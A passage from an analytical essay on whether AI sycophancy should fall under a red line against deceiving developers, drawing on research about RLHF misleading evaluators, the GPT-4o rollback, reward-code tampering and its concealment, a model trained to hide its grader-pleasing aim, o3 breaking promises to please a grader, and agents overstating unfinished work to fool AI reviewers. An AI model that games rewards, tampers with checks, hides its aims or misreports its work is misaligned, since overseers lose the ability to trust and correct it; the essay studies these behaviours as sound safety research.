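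In a separate experiment on imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but flattery influenced them just as much, so general suspicion of AI didn't protect them. However, participants did not learn that the reply was biased in their favor, which a developer would need to know to discount it.

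The closest evidence about people in charge comes from companies. *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012) reports management researcher Ithai Stern's finding that chief executives who receive a lot of flattery while their companies underperform are up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs. The proposed explanation, described in CBS News' *The evils of yes-men and groupthink*, is that flattery and agreement make executives overconfident, so they stick with bad strategies. The figure is only an association, but chief executives presumably know that subordinates flatter them, and knowing this doesn't seem to protect them from its effects.

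### Wrong answers that look right

Training on approval could also make oversight harder by making a system's mistakes more difficult to spot. An early experiment seemed to show this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn approval on reading questions and programming problems. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten to judge each program.

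After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. On reading questions, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. A reward based on more general preferences gave a similar rise, from 46.7% to 70.2%. For wrong programs, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a few answers could be misled in the same way.

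Their evidence has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for the models to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In a post with the same title, they add that they don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is best treated as a description of something that could go wrong, and its percentages shouldn't be used to estimate the harm.

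### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew in April 2025, is a better documented example, and it affected a developer. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company came to release it.

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some staff testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they mostly worried about tone and style, and none of the tests that informed the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results and user feedback more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

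But some of those numbers measured approval. OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the update and to compare it with the old model. A model that has learned to please users will do better on a test of whether users are pleased, even if its answers are no better.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company finished rolling out the update on a Friday, noticed a problem by Sunday, and began to withdraw it on Monday. The failure was serious but short, because ordinary use exposed it within days and OpenAI could still go back to the earlier model. Withdrawing the model within days would have been less reassuring if the undetected problem had been an ability to break into computer networks.

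The case fits awkwardly under a red line on deception. The model flattered its users and OpenAI misread the results, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model told staff anything false about itself. Sycophancy can therefore weaken oversight without the model misrepresenting anything to an overseer, and better measurements would help more than a ban on deception. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release.

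### Overselling and AI reviewers

People also learn about an AI system's work from the system's own reports. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued in April 2026 that these reports are often too favorable. His post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, draws mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, not on a controlled study, and newer models have since replaced both.

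On large tasks that were hard to check, Greenblatt found that the systems often left parts undone and reported that they had finished. Their summaries listed everything they had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out what they had skipped. He would feel he was making good progress and later discover that things had gone much less well. A summary that makes the user's project look more successful than it is can mislead an overseer in much the same way as overpraise, though it isn't quite sycophancy, because the system isn't matching an opinion the user has expressed.

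A developer might have another AI system check the work, and Greenblatt found that this helped in fairly simple cases. In harder ones he saw several problems:

- When a system set up its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews.
- Misleading write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that the system had done work it hadn't. Occasionally this happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.
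- Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results looked better.

He also gave reasons not to read too much into this. He used AI systems on unusually hard tasks and let them run unsupervised for a long time, which probably made the problems more common. He had not seen Anthropic's systems tell a direct, clearly intentional lie. When he asked a system whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, so a direct question often recovered what the summary had left out. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected something similar to persist on tasks very hard to check.

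### What carries over to developers

Most of these experiments studied ordinary users, who solved a number puzzle or discussed a quarrel. No participant had to decide whether to release an AI system, and few had much reason to think about sycophancy. Developers are more likely to be on guard and have time to investigate, so effects such as the 25% rise in people's sense of being right may not appear in a safety team.

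The loss of information carries over to experts, because agreement that the system would have given anyway is weak evidence however much the listener knows. Expertise helps by making people less likely to act on such agreement and by giving them other ways to find out the truth.

It is less clear how much developers trust flattering systems. The GPT-4o update suggests that expert staff can make mistakes when their measurements partly reflect user approval. Greenblatt knew about the problem well and still found that work had gone worse than it first seemed. These cases make it hard to believe that developers are immune, but they don't show how often flattery changes a release decision. A useful experiment would give safety researchers real test reports with known flaws, along with a review of each report by either an honest or a sycophantic AI, and count how many flawed tests the researchers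 accept.

### The case for modest harm, and a reply

One could argue that the damage is modest because developers rarely have to take a system's word for anything. They have automated tests, logs of what the system did, colleagues, and outside auditors. If a system wrongly praises a piece of code, the code may crash when someone runs it. Developers therefore often learn the true answer, unlike the boss in the yes-man model, who never does. They can also measure sycophancy and train against it.

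This argument works well for two of the four test cases. In the wrong-date case, there is no harm to prevent. The praised memo may lead to a worse design, but a colleague who reads it can point that out, and ordinary design reviews exist to catch such problems.

It works less well for the flawed safety test, because there the other instrument is what failed. The false endorsement removed a chance to find the flaw. The damage is probably small if the company has three other sound tests of the same model, but if its case for release depends on this one, the damage could be as great as the worst harm the model can cause.

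In the self-assessment case, the system's agreement does almost no harm if the developer ignores it and tests the ability directly. The danger is that the developer will take it as confirmation and skip the test.

The defense also depends on people reading the logs and judging the tests. AI systems can take over that work too, and Greenblatt expects developers will need to hand them nearly all safety work once the systems are capable enough. A second AI reviewer then helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

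Suppose each reviewer on a panel of three misses 20% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same flaw only 0.8% of the time. But if 10% of serious flaws come with a write-up that persuades every reviewer, and the rest of their mistakes are independent, the panel will miss about 10% of serious flaws. A panel of a hundred would do hardly any better.

Greenblatt's observations give reason to expect that real AI reviewers share some mistakes, since his reviewers sometimes believed the misleading write-ups they were supposed to check. The observations don't show how many mistakes reviewers share, which would have to be measured. Reviewers built from the same model, or trained on the same people's approval, might also share a tendency to favor what the developer hopes is true.

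Agreement among reviewers can be misleading for another reason. In the yes-man model, a boss with several employees can also pay each of them for coming close to the others' estimates. Hanson points out that this gives employees a reason to study common opinion instead of the problem, so the boss should mostly keep them from discussing their work with each other. A developer can do something similar by giving each AI reviewer the raw test results without the write-up, the other reviews or the developer's own conclusion. That should reduce mistakes caused by persuasion, but not blind spots that the reviewers share because of their training.

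## What sycophancy shows about a system's disposition

Agreeing to a wrong date harms nobody, and colleagues will usually catch the faults in an overpraised memo. One might still want a red line to cover both, because of what they suggest about the system's disposition, meaning a stable tendency that explains its behavior across situations. A system that calls a dull memo excellent because it puts approval above truth might also call a dangerous model safe. As an argument for the red line, this runs:

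1. A system that flatters its developers has a disposition to put approval above truth.
2. A system with that disposition will also mislead them about dangerous matters when the truth would cost it approval.
3. A red line against deceiving developers and overseers should keep such systems out of use.
4. The red line should therefore cover flattery, even when the flattery itself does no harm.

If the argument works, overseers can use flattery, which is easy to detect, as a warning that a system may be hiding a dangerous ability, which is hard to detect.

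### How much a flattering answer shows

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 systems, 50 would hide a dangerous ability in order to win approval. Of those 50, 45 flatter a developer during the test. 760 of the 950 harmless systems also do, because developers so often train systems on approval. Seeing a system flatter a developer therefore raises the chance that it is one of the dangerous ones from 5% to 5.6% (45 ÷ 805).

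In this example, flattery is weak evidence that a system is dangerous because 90% of the dangerous systems flatter and 80% of the harmless ones do too, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. A rarer behavior can be much stronger evidence. If 15 of the dangerous systems and 19 of the harmless ones alter a log to hide a failed test, the likelihood ratio is 15, and a system that does it has a 44% chance of being dangerous.

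Nobody knows how much more likely dangerous systems are to flatter than harmless ones, but the ratio has an upper limit. At most 100% of dangerous systems can flatter, so if 80% of harmless ones do, the ratio can't exceed 1.25. All four models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested for excessive praise showed some of it, which suggests that the limit is low.

Repetition doesn't help much either. Once an overseer knows that a system habitually flatters people, another compliment adds almost no evidence of danger, unless dangerous systems also flatter more often than harmless ones. Each flattering answer would have to be independent evidence for ten of them to multiply the odds by 1.125 ten times, which would more than triple them.

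### Agreement that nobody's approval rewarded

Training can also increase agreement without ever rewarding approval. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested one of the four options, and only correct answers earned a reward. The share of hints that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%.

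After training on 1,600 questions, the models answered new questions that came with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The wrong hints had almost no effect on models whose training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or on models trained without hints.

The likely reason is that a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. A model that is bad at arithmetic can therefore improve its accuracy by following a hint that is right half the time, but gains nothing from one that is right a quarter of the time.

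Soubki and colleagues describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how common a trait is from one generation to the next. For a trait that an observer can read off the answer itself, it says:

change in how common the trait is = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't, ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. If 40% of answers follow the hint and one step makes each of them 10% more likely, they then make up 44% of answers, and the covariance is 0.44 − 0.40, or 4 percentage points. Following hints spreads because it tends to accompany correct answers, just as selective breeding for one trait brings others along. Summed over a whole run, the estimates came within 3.3 percentage points of the change the researchers measured.

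An overseer who saw only the finished model would probably call it a sycophant. But it had learned to rely on a source that used to be helpful, which is closer to the deference that Shapira and colleagues explain as updating on evidence. The experiment is limited because the model is tiny and the hints came from a third person instead of the user. The explanation also fits agreement better than praise, since a compliment doesn't help anyone get a sum right, and the two are separable inside models. Still, the experiment is a clear counterexample to the first premise, at least for agreement.

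### From flattery to tampering

The best-known evidence that flattery can lead to something worse is an experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, summarized in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained Claude 2-generation models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the earliest task, a model could earn rewards by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers put the model in a situation they never trained it on, giving it access to what looked like the code that calculated its own reward.

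After the whole series, the model changed the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change the code in 100,000 trials.

The series of tasks made tampering more likely. But the disposition argument depends on a stronger claim, that a system that flatters will probably do something worse. A model that had learned flattery and several kinds of cheating still left the reward code alone more than 99.8% of the time. The final counts also don't isolate the effect of flattery, since the model had also practiced cheating on checklists.

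Another result supports the argument better. When the researchers trained the model to stop being sycophantic, it tampered substantially less, so the two behaviors seem to have something in common, but it didn't stop tampering altogether. Anthropic also stressed how artificial the setup was. The researchers told the models they were in training and gave them a hidden scratchpad for planning, and the company made no claim about how models in everyday use would behave.

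People who had read the samples soon objected to the counts. Any change to the reward code counted as tampering, whatever the reason. The code returned a reward of −10 every time, which no working training system would do. The model had been asked to report how many rounds of training had taken place, but it had no way to find out. In many samples it decided that the code was broken and tried to fix it, and it often told the user what it had changed.

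Ryan Greenblatt, who was working with the same team on a different project, reviewed the first 25 of 48 samples in which the model changed the reward. He thought 14 showed a bad motive, though the model might have told the user about the change. Only 6 seemed fairly clearly malign and undisclosed. He advised readers to cut the published results to a half or a quarter, which would reduce 45 cases to roughly 11 to 22.

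Denison's team replied that rewriting the reward code is objectionable whatever the motive, because the user had asked only for a number. They also suspected that some of the innocent explanations were excuses, since another part of the training rewarded answers that sounded helpful and honest. Greenblatt doubted this at first but found it more likely after reading more samples. The team's main point was that they had set out to show such behavior was possible, and halving a tiny number doesn't change that. They agreed that they had cut too much discussion of the model's reasoning from the paper. They published the seven samples in which the model hid what it had done, and added that in several of them it had honestly attempted the task and made edits out of confusion.

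The reply supports the claim that tampering can emerge from milder cheating, but it is weaker evidence for a red line on deception, where disclosure matters a great deal. A system that edits the code and then says so may have done something dangerous, but it hasn't misled anyone about it. About a quarter of the cases come close to deception, according to Greenblatt's labels.

Another participant in the dispute pointed out that training will reinforce tampering if it is ever rewarded. Its rarity is therefore only limited reassurance, and the exact rate matters less than whether the system ever gets a chance to tamper during the developer's training.

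### A model built to please its grader

The disposition argument assumes that scattered instances of flattery can come from one underlying aim. In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model in which this was true, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it.

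The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, which score answers during training. The documents described some 50 quirks that reward models supposedly rate highly, such as ending an answer with film recommendations. The researchers then trained the model to prefer answers that exploited these quirks, but left five quirks out of this second stage. The model began to exploit those five as well, although it had only read about them. It seems to have learned the general aim of scoring well with reward models, not just a list of habits.

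Next, the researchers trained the model to keep this aim secret. Before this stage, when asked why it had added film recommendations to an explanation of photosynthesis, the model attributed them to biases in the reward models. Afterwards, it said it found such suggestions valuable. Automated interrogators ran 100 conversations in each of three setups and got almost no confessions, even when they had been given the secret.

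The researchers found an internal feature that became active when the model recommended films, encouraged people to vote or added needless decimal places. It also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so its activity alone would be a poor sign of these behaviours.

This is the best argument for taking trivial behavior seriously, because an unwanted film recommendation was a symptom of a hidden aim. But the researchers deliberately gave the model that aim and separately trained it to conceal it. The experiment shows that flattery can have such a cause, but not that it often does. It also suggests that asking a flattering system about its motives is a weak test.

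### Cheating and wider misbehavior

Later work has mostly moved from flattery to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat this way during training also misbehaved in unrelated situations. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists deception and sabotage of research among the behaviors that such cheating might lead to.

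How much the misbehavior spreads seems to depend partly on what the cheating meant in context. Developers can reduce the spread by telling a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, although some bad effects can remain. Context presumably matters for flattery too. A developer who asks for encouragement and gets too much of it learns little about the system, but would learn more if the praise continued after a request for blunt criticism.

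Most sycophancy is also a fairly mild form of cheating. A system that calls a memo excellent hasn't broken into anything or ignored an instruction. Applying the findings on reward hacking to flattery takes a further inference, and predictions about which traits go together have not been very accurate so far. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to predict how training a model to show more or less of one trait would change others, across 24 traits. A useless entry would score about 0 and a perfect one about 0.85. The best outside entry scored 0.36, or 0.28 if the cells it left blank count as predictions of no change. People can predict these effects better than chance, but not well enough to justify banning one trait as a stand-in for another.

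### Siding with the grader against the developer

A direct test of the disposition would measure whose approval a system seeks. This is hard to observe because a system that does what its developer wants and one that does what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards will act identically as long as the developer and grader agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these systems apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception and related risks.

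Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that targeted ability and included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. Stating both preferences matters because a model trained only on documents about the grader may treat the grader's preference as its developers' too.

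Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its programming task by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which the copies broke it:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

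In one example, the late version recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the tests would decide its score, made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

The late version was also more sensitive to the grader on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's preference influenced the model more as training went on, while the model's handling of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat. That training raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

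Compared with Denison's experiment, this is much stronger evidence that ordinary training can produce a system that puts approval above honesty. It comes from a real training run, and the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader instead of guessing at its motives. However, the o3 versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. It was a course project on a different model, so it hardly refutes the original result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce the tendency.

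The late version of o3 went against what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted, so it was not flattering its developers. Pleasing a developer and pleasing a grader are different dispositions. When the researchers trained three models to favor users, graders or leadership, they could mostly tell them apart with their method. A system that praises a memo could have any of these three dispositions, or none of them.

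Their definition of reward-seeking is also too narrow for the disposition argument, because it describes what a model does on a particular kind of task rather than a trait the model has or lacks. A model might rely on simple habits to satisfy people in conversation, yet reason explicitly about graders when it writes code. If so, flattery in a chat about a memo is weak evidence of how it would handle a safety test.

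### When training favors a general strategy

The link between flattery and a broader disposition may get stronger as developers train systems on more kinds of task. Complimenting people earns rewards only from graders who like compliments, while working out what the grader wants and supplying it can earn rewards in conversation, programming and research. Broader training may therefore reinforce the general strategy more than the narrow habit.

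This idea began as a hypothesis in a simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*. In that model, reasoning about rewards can dominate after training even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a fuller framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward.

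If that is right, today's flattery and next year's may not have the same cause. In a narrowly trained system, sycophancy is probably an isolated habit that raters happened to like, but in a very broadly trained one it is more likely to be one result of a general tendency to seek approval. That wouldn't necessarily make flattery a better warning sign, because a system that is good at working out what graders want will also notice when they dislike flattery, and may stop.

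### Seeking apparent success

Greenblatt uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for what he saw in the systems that left work unfinished and reported success. A system with this tendency tries to look as though it has done well, whether or not it has. He distinguishes this from sabotage, in which a system makes the work fail on purpose. Sycophancy fits apparent-success-seeking rather well, since people tend to think a conversation has gone well when the system agrees with them.

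Flattery can be decent evidence that a system wants to look successful but almost no evidence that it is a saboteur. A system that wants to look successful has a reason to endorse a developer's safety test. A saboteur might endorse the test too, but it might just as easily criticize small faults to earn trust, and it has no need to praise anyone's memo. It would also be odd for a saboteur to admit to skipping instructions as readily as Greenblatt's systems did.

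Two Redwood Research pieces make a similar distinction. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centered on doing well in training and tests. It says that current systems increasingly fit this description, though their misbehavior is "still somewhat incoherent". *Fitness-Seekers* contrasts such systems with schemers, which seek good scores only to protect some long-term goal. A schemer has to keep checking whether good behavior still serves that goal. If the answer is always yes during training, the extra reasoning never changes what the system does and may disappear, leaving a system that just aims to score well.

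That argument is plausible but speculative, and behavior alone may not settle the matter. A system that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else have the same reason to behave well while someone is watching.

Seeking apparent success can do the same harm as sabotage. In the flawed safety test, the developer gets a false endorsement either way and releases the model on the same flawed evidence. But the remedies differ, because an overseer can often expose a system that seeks apparent success by checking its work or asking it a direct question, while a saboteur would prepare for both.

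### Punishing a sign or investigating it

Even if flattery were a good sign of a dangerous disposition, it wouldn't follow that the red line should prohibit flattery. The third premise is about keeping dangerous systems out of use, while the conclusion is about punishing something that many harmless systems also do. Similarly, tax inspectors may audit a company because its accounts look unusually neat, even though neat accounts aren't an offense.

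Among the 1,000 imaginary systems, a ban on flattery would catch 45 dangerous systems and 760 harmless ones. Suppose regulators instead investigate those 805 systems with a test that detects 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The test would flag 36 dangerous systems and about 15 harmless ones. A flagged system would have roughly a 71% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5.6% for a system known only to have flattered someone.

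In the example, regulators who used flattery as the trigger would investigate 805 of the 1,000 systems and still miss the five dangerous ones that never flatter. If they can investigate 805 systems, they should probably investigate all 1,000. Flattery is more useful for deciding where to look within a system, or as a trigger when it is unusual, such as when a system endorses a safety test after being asked for blunt criticism.

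A supporter of punishment could answer that it gives developers a strong reason to train flattery out. Doing so has a real benefit, since it also reduced tampering in Denison's experiment. But some tampering remained after the flattery was gone, so an overseer who relied on flattery as a warning sign would have wrongly cleared that model.

Hu and colleagues warn that penalizing cheating that an automated monitor detects may also teach a system to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. Any rule that punishes a symptom carries this risk, since developers may remove the symptom and leave the cause. They propose instead confining what the system learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In small models, this prevented even some cheating that the monitors missed, but nobody has shown that it works for flattery in large systems.

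Overseers can use evidence in an investigation that they would ignore under a ban. If a system has praised a mediocre memo, they can ask it for a rating under a neutral prompt, then request criticism and see whether it still praises the memo. If it has endorsed a flawed safety test, they can recheck the other safety work it has approved and look in its written reasoning or internal activity for signs that it was thinking about graders. The case of the wrong date hardly justifies more than a log entry. In the self-assessment case, they should test whether the system can break into a protected network rather than ask it why it agreed, because the model that Marks and colleagues built shows how well a system can learn to hide its aims.

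## Whether counting sycophancy would trivialize the red line

The practical objection to counting sycophancy doesn't depend on whether flattery is false or insincere. It is about what happens to a prohibition that systems break all the time:

1. A red line works only if breaches are rare and plainly unacceptable, so that each one gets a serious response.
2. Sycophancy is common and often mild.
3. If it counts as deception, breaches will therefore be routine, and most will be mild.
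4. Nobody keeps responding seriously to routine, mild breaches, so the response to dangerous ones will weaken too.

The fourth step matters most, because a broad rule would be untidy but fairly harmless if regulators could ignore the mild breaches and still punish the rest.

### How many breaches a broad rule would produce

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined 37,657 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude what to do in their own lives, such as whether to accept a job. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them.

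Suppose the same rate held for 100,000 conversations between developers and a system, producing 9,000 candidate breaches. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,250 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. The system would also be very unlikely to pass a test before release, because the chance of at least one sycophantic answer in 50 such conversations is about 99%.

The real rate for developers could be much lower or higher. Anthropic studied people who wanted personal advice and left out requests for objective information, which developers probably make more often. The rate also depended heavily on the subject, at 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. On the other hand, the rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. Developers often push back on purpose to see what a system will do.

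The classifier also covered more than misrepresentation. It assessed whether Claude pushed back, held its position, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It didn't compare Claude's answer with the answer to a neutral prompt or check whether any decision depended on what Claude said. Many of the 9,000 candidates would probably prove immaterial.

Developers can reduce the rate of sycophancy, but probably not enough to make a red line that counts every instance workable. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, though it can't say how much of the improvement came from its new training data. Halving 9,000 cases would still leave 4,500, and getting down to nine would take a thousandfold reduction.

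### Three properties of a good red line

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article from March 2025, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council propose that a red line should ideally have three properties:

- Clarity: the prohibited behavior is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a breach is a severe harm and clearly violates social norms.
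- Universality: the rule applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

Sycophancy as a whole does badly on all three. Benchmarks disagree about which models are sycophantic, much of it does no severe harm, and the right amount of praise depends on who is receiving it. The four test cases do much less uniformly:

| Case | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality |
|---|---|---|---|
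| Praised memo | Poor, unless the developer asked for a score | No | Poor, because people differ in how freely they praise |
| Wrong date | Good | No | Good |
| Flawed safety test | Fairly good, if experts agree on the flaw | Yes | Good |
| Self-assessment | Good, if someone can test the ability | Yes | Good |

The wrong date shows the risk of relying on clarity alone, because it is the easiest case to measure even though it least warrants an international response.

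Russell and the other contributors concede that some of their own examples lack one of the properties, a clear definition. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because its effectiveness depends on what the user already knows, and countries disagree about what counts as discrimination. Most people would still want a red line on weapons advice, and an unclear boundary is tolerable when the harm is that severe. Mild flattery also has an unclear boundary but does little harm, so the same reasoning doesn't support a red line on it.

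The contributors also want compliance to be difficult, so that a red line pushes developers to build safer systems and a simple output filter isn't enough. A ban on flattery could fail this requirement, since a developer could install a filter that deletes "excellent" and "great question". The system would stop complimenting people but still endorse the flawed safety test.

### An avalanche of caveats

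Courts have worried before that a rule about honesty could lead people to disclose too many unimportant facts. The Supreme Court rejected a low threshold of materiality in *TSC* partly for this reason. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that managers who risk heavy liability for insignificant omissions may "simply bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information" (opinion reproduced on FindLaw). He added that requiring disclosure of some facts may do more harm than good.

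An AI developer could react in the same way. If any unwarranted agreement might count as a breach, the safest course would be to train the system to attach every reservation it can find to every answer. A developer who asked about the flawed safety test would then get forty comments, most of them about minor matters such as punctuation and fonts, and might miss the fatal flaw among them even though the system had concealed nothing.

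Marshall's warning was a prediction, and he cited no evidence of companies doing this. The court's remedy, a higher threshold of importance, is more instructive. It supports excluding trivial falsehoods from a red line, but not excluding important ones because they were flattering.

### Crying wolf

There is a formal model of how too many reports can destroy information. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, studied banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government so that investigators know where to look for money laundering. A bank can be fined for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. (Someone once reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.)

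In the model, a bank that screens a transfer gets an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is suspicious. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report. In an example with made-up numbers, 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the signal is right 80% of the time. It marks 260 transfers as suspicious, and 80 of those are laundering. Of the other 740, only 20 are.

Suppose the government can investigate 185 transfers. If the bank reports only the suspicious ones, investigators can look into 148 of those and 37 of the rest, and they will catch about 47 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000, the reports don't help investigators choose where to look, and the same 185 investigations catch 18 or 19 launderers, as many as they would with no reports.

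Whether the bank reports everything depends on the fine. It will report a transfer that looks innocent whenever

chance that it is laundering × chance that investigators catch it unreported × fine > cost of a report

For an innocent-looking transfer, the first chance is 20 ÷ 740, or about 2.7%. The second is 5%, since investigators look into 37 of the 740. If a report costs $100, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds $74,000. If screening a transfer costs $30, the bank won't screen when the fine is below about $14,000. Only fines between those two figures produce useful reports.

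Takáts concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, which is awkward for anyone drafting a red line. A government that takes laundering more seriously will investigate more, which already makes an unreported case riskier for the bank. In the example, doubling the chance of being caught halves the upper limit on the fine to $37,000, so a $50,000 fine that used to work now makes the bank report everything. Governments that think AI deception is very dangerous will be tempted to both investigate harder and raise the penalty.

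Second, cheap reporting makes the problem worse. If software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $10 and screening still costs $30, no fine will make the bank screen without also making it report everything. Screening becomes worthwhile only if the fine is above about $8,150, but the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds $7,400. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report, because every report dilutes the value of the others. Automatic sycophancy classifiers could make reporting almost free for AI developers, although they would also make screening cheaper, which helps. Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* describes a similar worry that AI agents at banks may produce a surge of suspicious activity reports and more noise.

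Narrowing the definition of a breach wouldn't by itself keep the red line from becoming trivial. Suppose only 100 of 100,000 developer conversations contain a false endorsement that matters. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 90 real cases and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct.

### What happened to the banks

American evidence up to 2004 fits the model. Takáts found that fines and reports both rose steeply, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. That is only a correlation, and other things could have reduced prosecutions, such as a shift in prosecutors' priorities after the September 11 attacks in 2001.

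Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts more than 4.1 million reports filed in 2025, about 8% more than the year before. In Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, an investigator at the US Internal Revenue Service complains that "if everything is important, then nothing is important."

People disagree about whether suspicious activity reports are still useful. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that only 11.7% of IRS investigations began with one. But according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025), more than 87% of the investigations that the IRS's criminal division recommended for prosecution had a related filing. Both figures can be true, because an investigation that starts elsewhere can still draw on a report already on file. The 87% is weaker evidence than it seems, though,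 because it also covers routine reports of large cash transactions, and banks and other firms file about 20 million of those a year.

Two Italian studies suggest that over-reporting is avoidable, or at least sometimes worthwhile. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared reports before and after bank inspections, and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, not just more poor ones. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied Italy after a reform meant to make reports more accurate. It concluded that bankers probably did over-report, but that the gain in deterrence made up for the loss in accuracy.

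The AI case also differs from the banking model in a way that favors a red line. In the model, a bank can't fit everything it knows into a short report, and nobody can reconstruct its suspicion afterwards. An AI developer can attach the whole transcript, the system's answer to a neutral prompt and a note of what decision depended on the answer. An overseer could sort such reports by importance, but not a bare tally of breaches. So the danger is mainly a rule that counts breaches without ranking them, especially if it penalizes developers only for the ones they miss.

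### A broad law and restrained prosecutors

A prohibition can also cover trivial cases even if no one enforces it in most of them. The Supreme Court's *Brogan v. United States* (1998) concerned such a law, which made it a crime to knowingly and willfully tell a federal agency anything false.

James Brogan, a union officer, had taken cash from a company whose workers his union represented. In 1993 federal agents came to his home and asked whether he had received any cash or gifts from the company. He said no. The agents already had company records showing that he had. A jury found him guilty of both taking the money and making a false statement.

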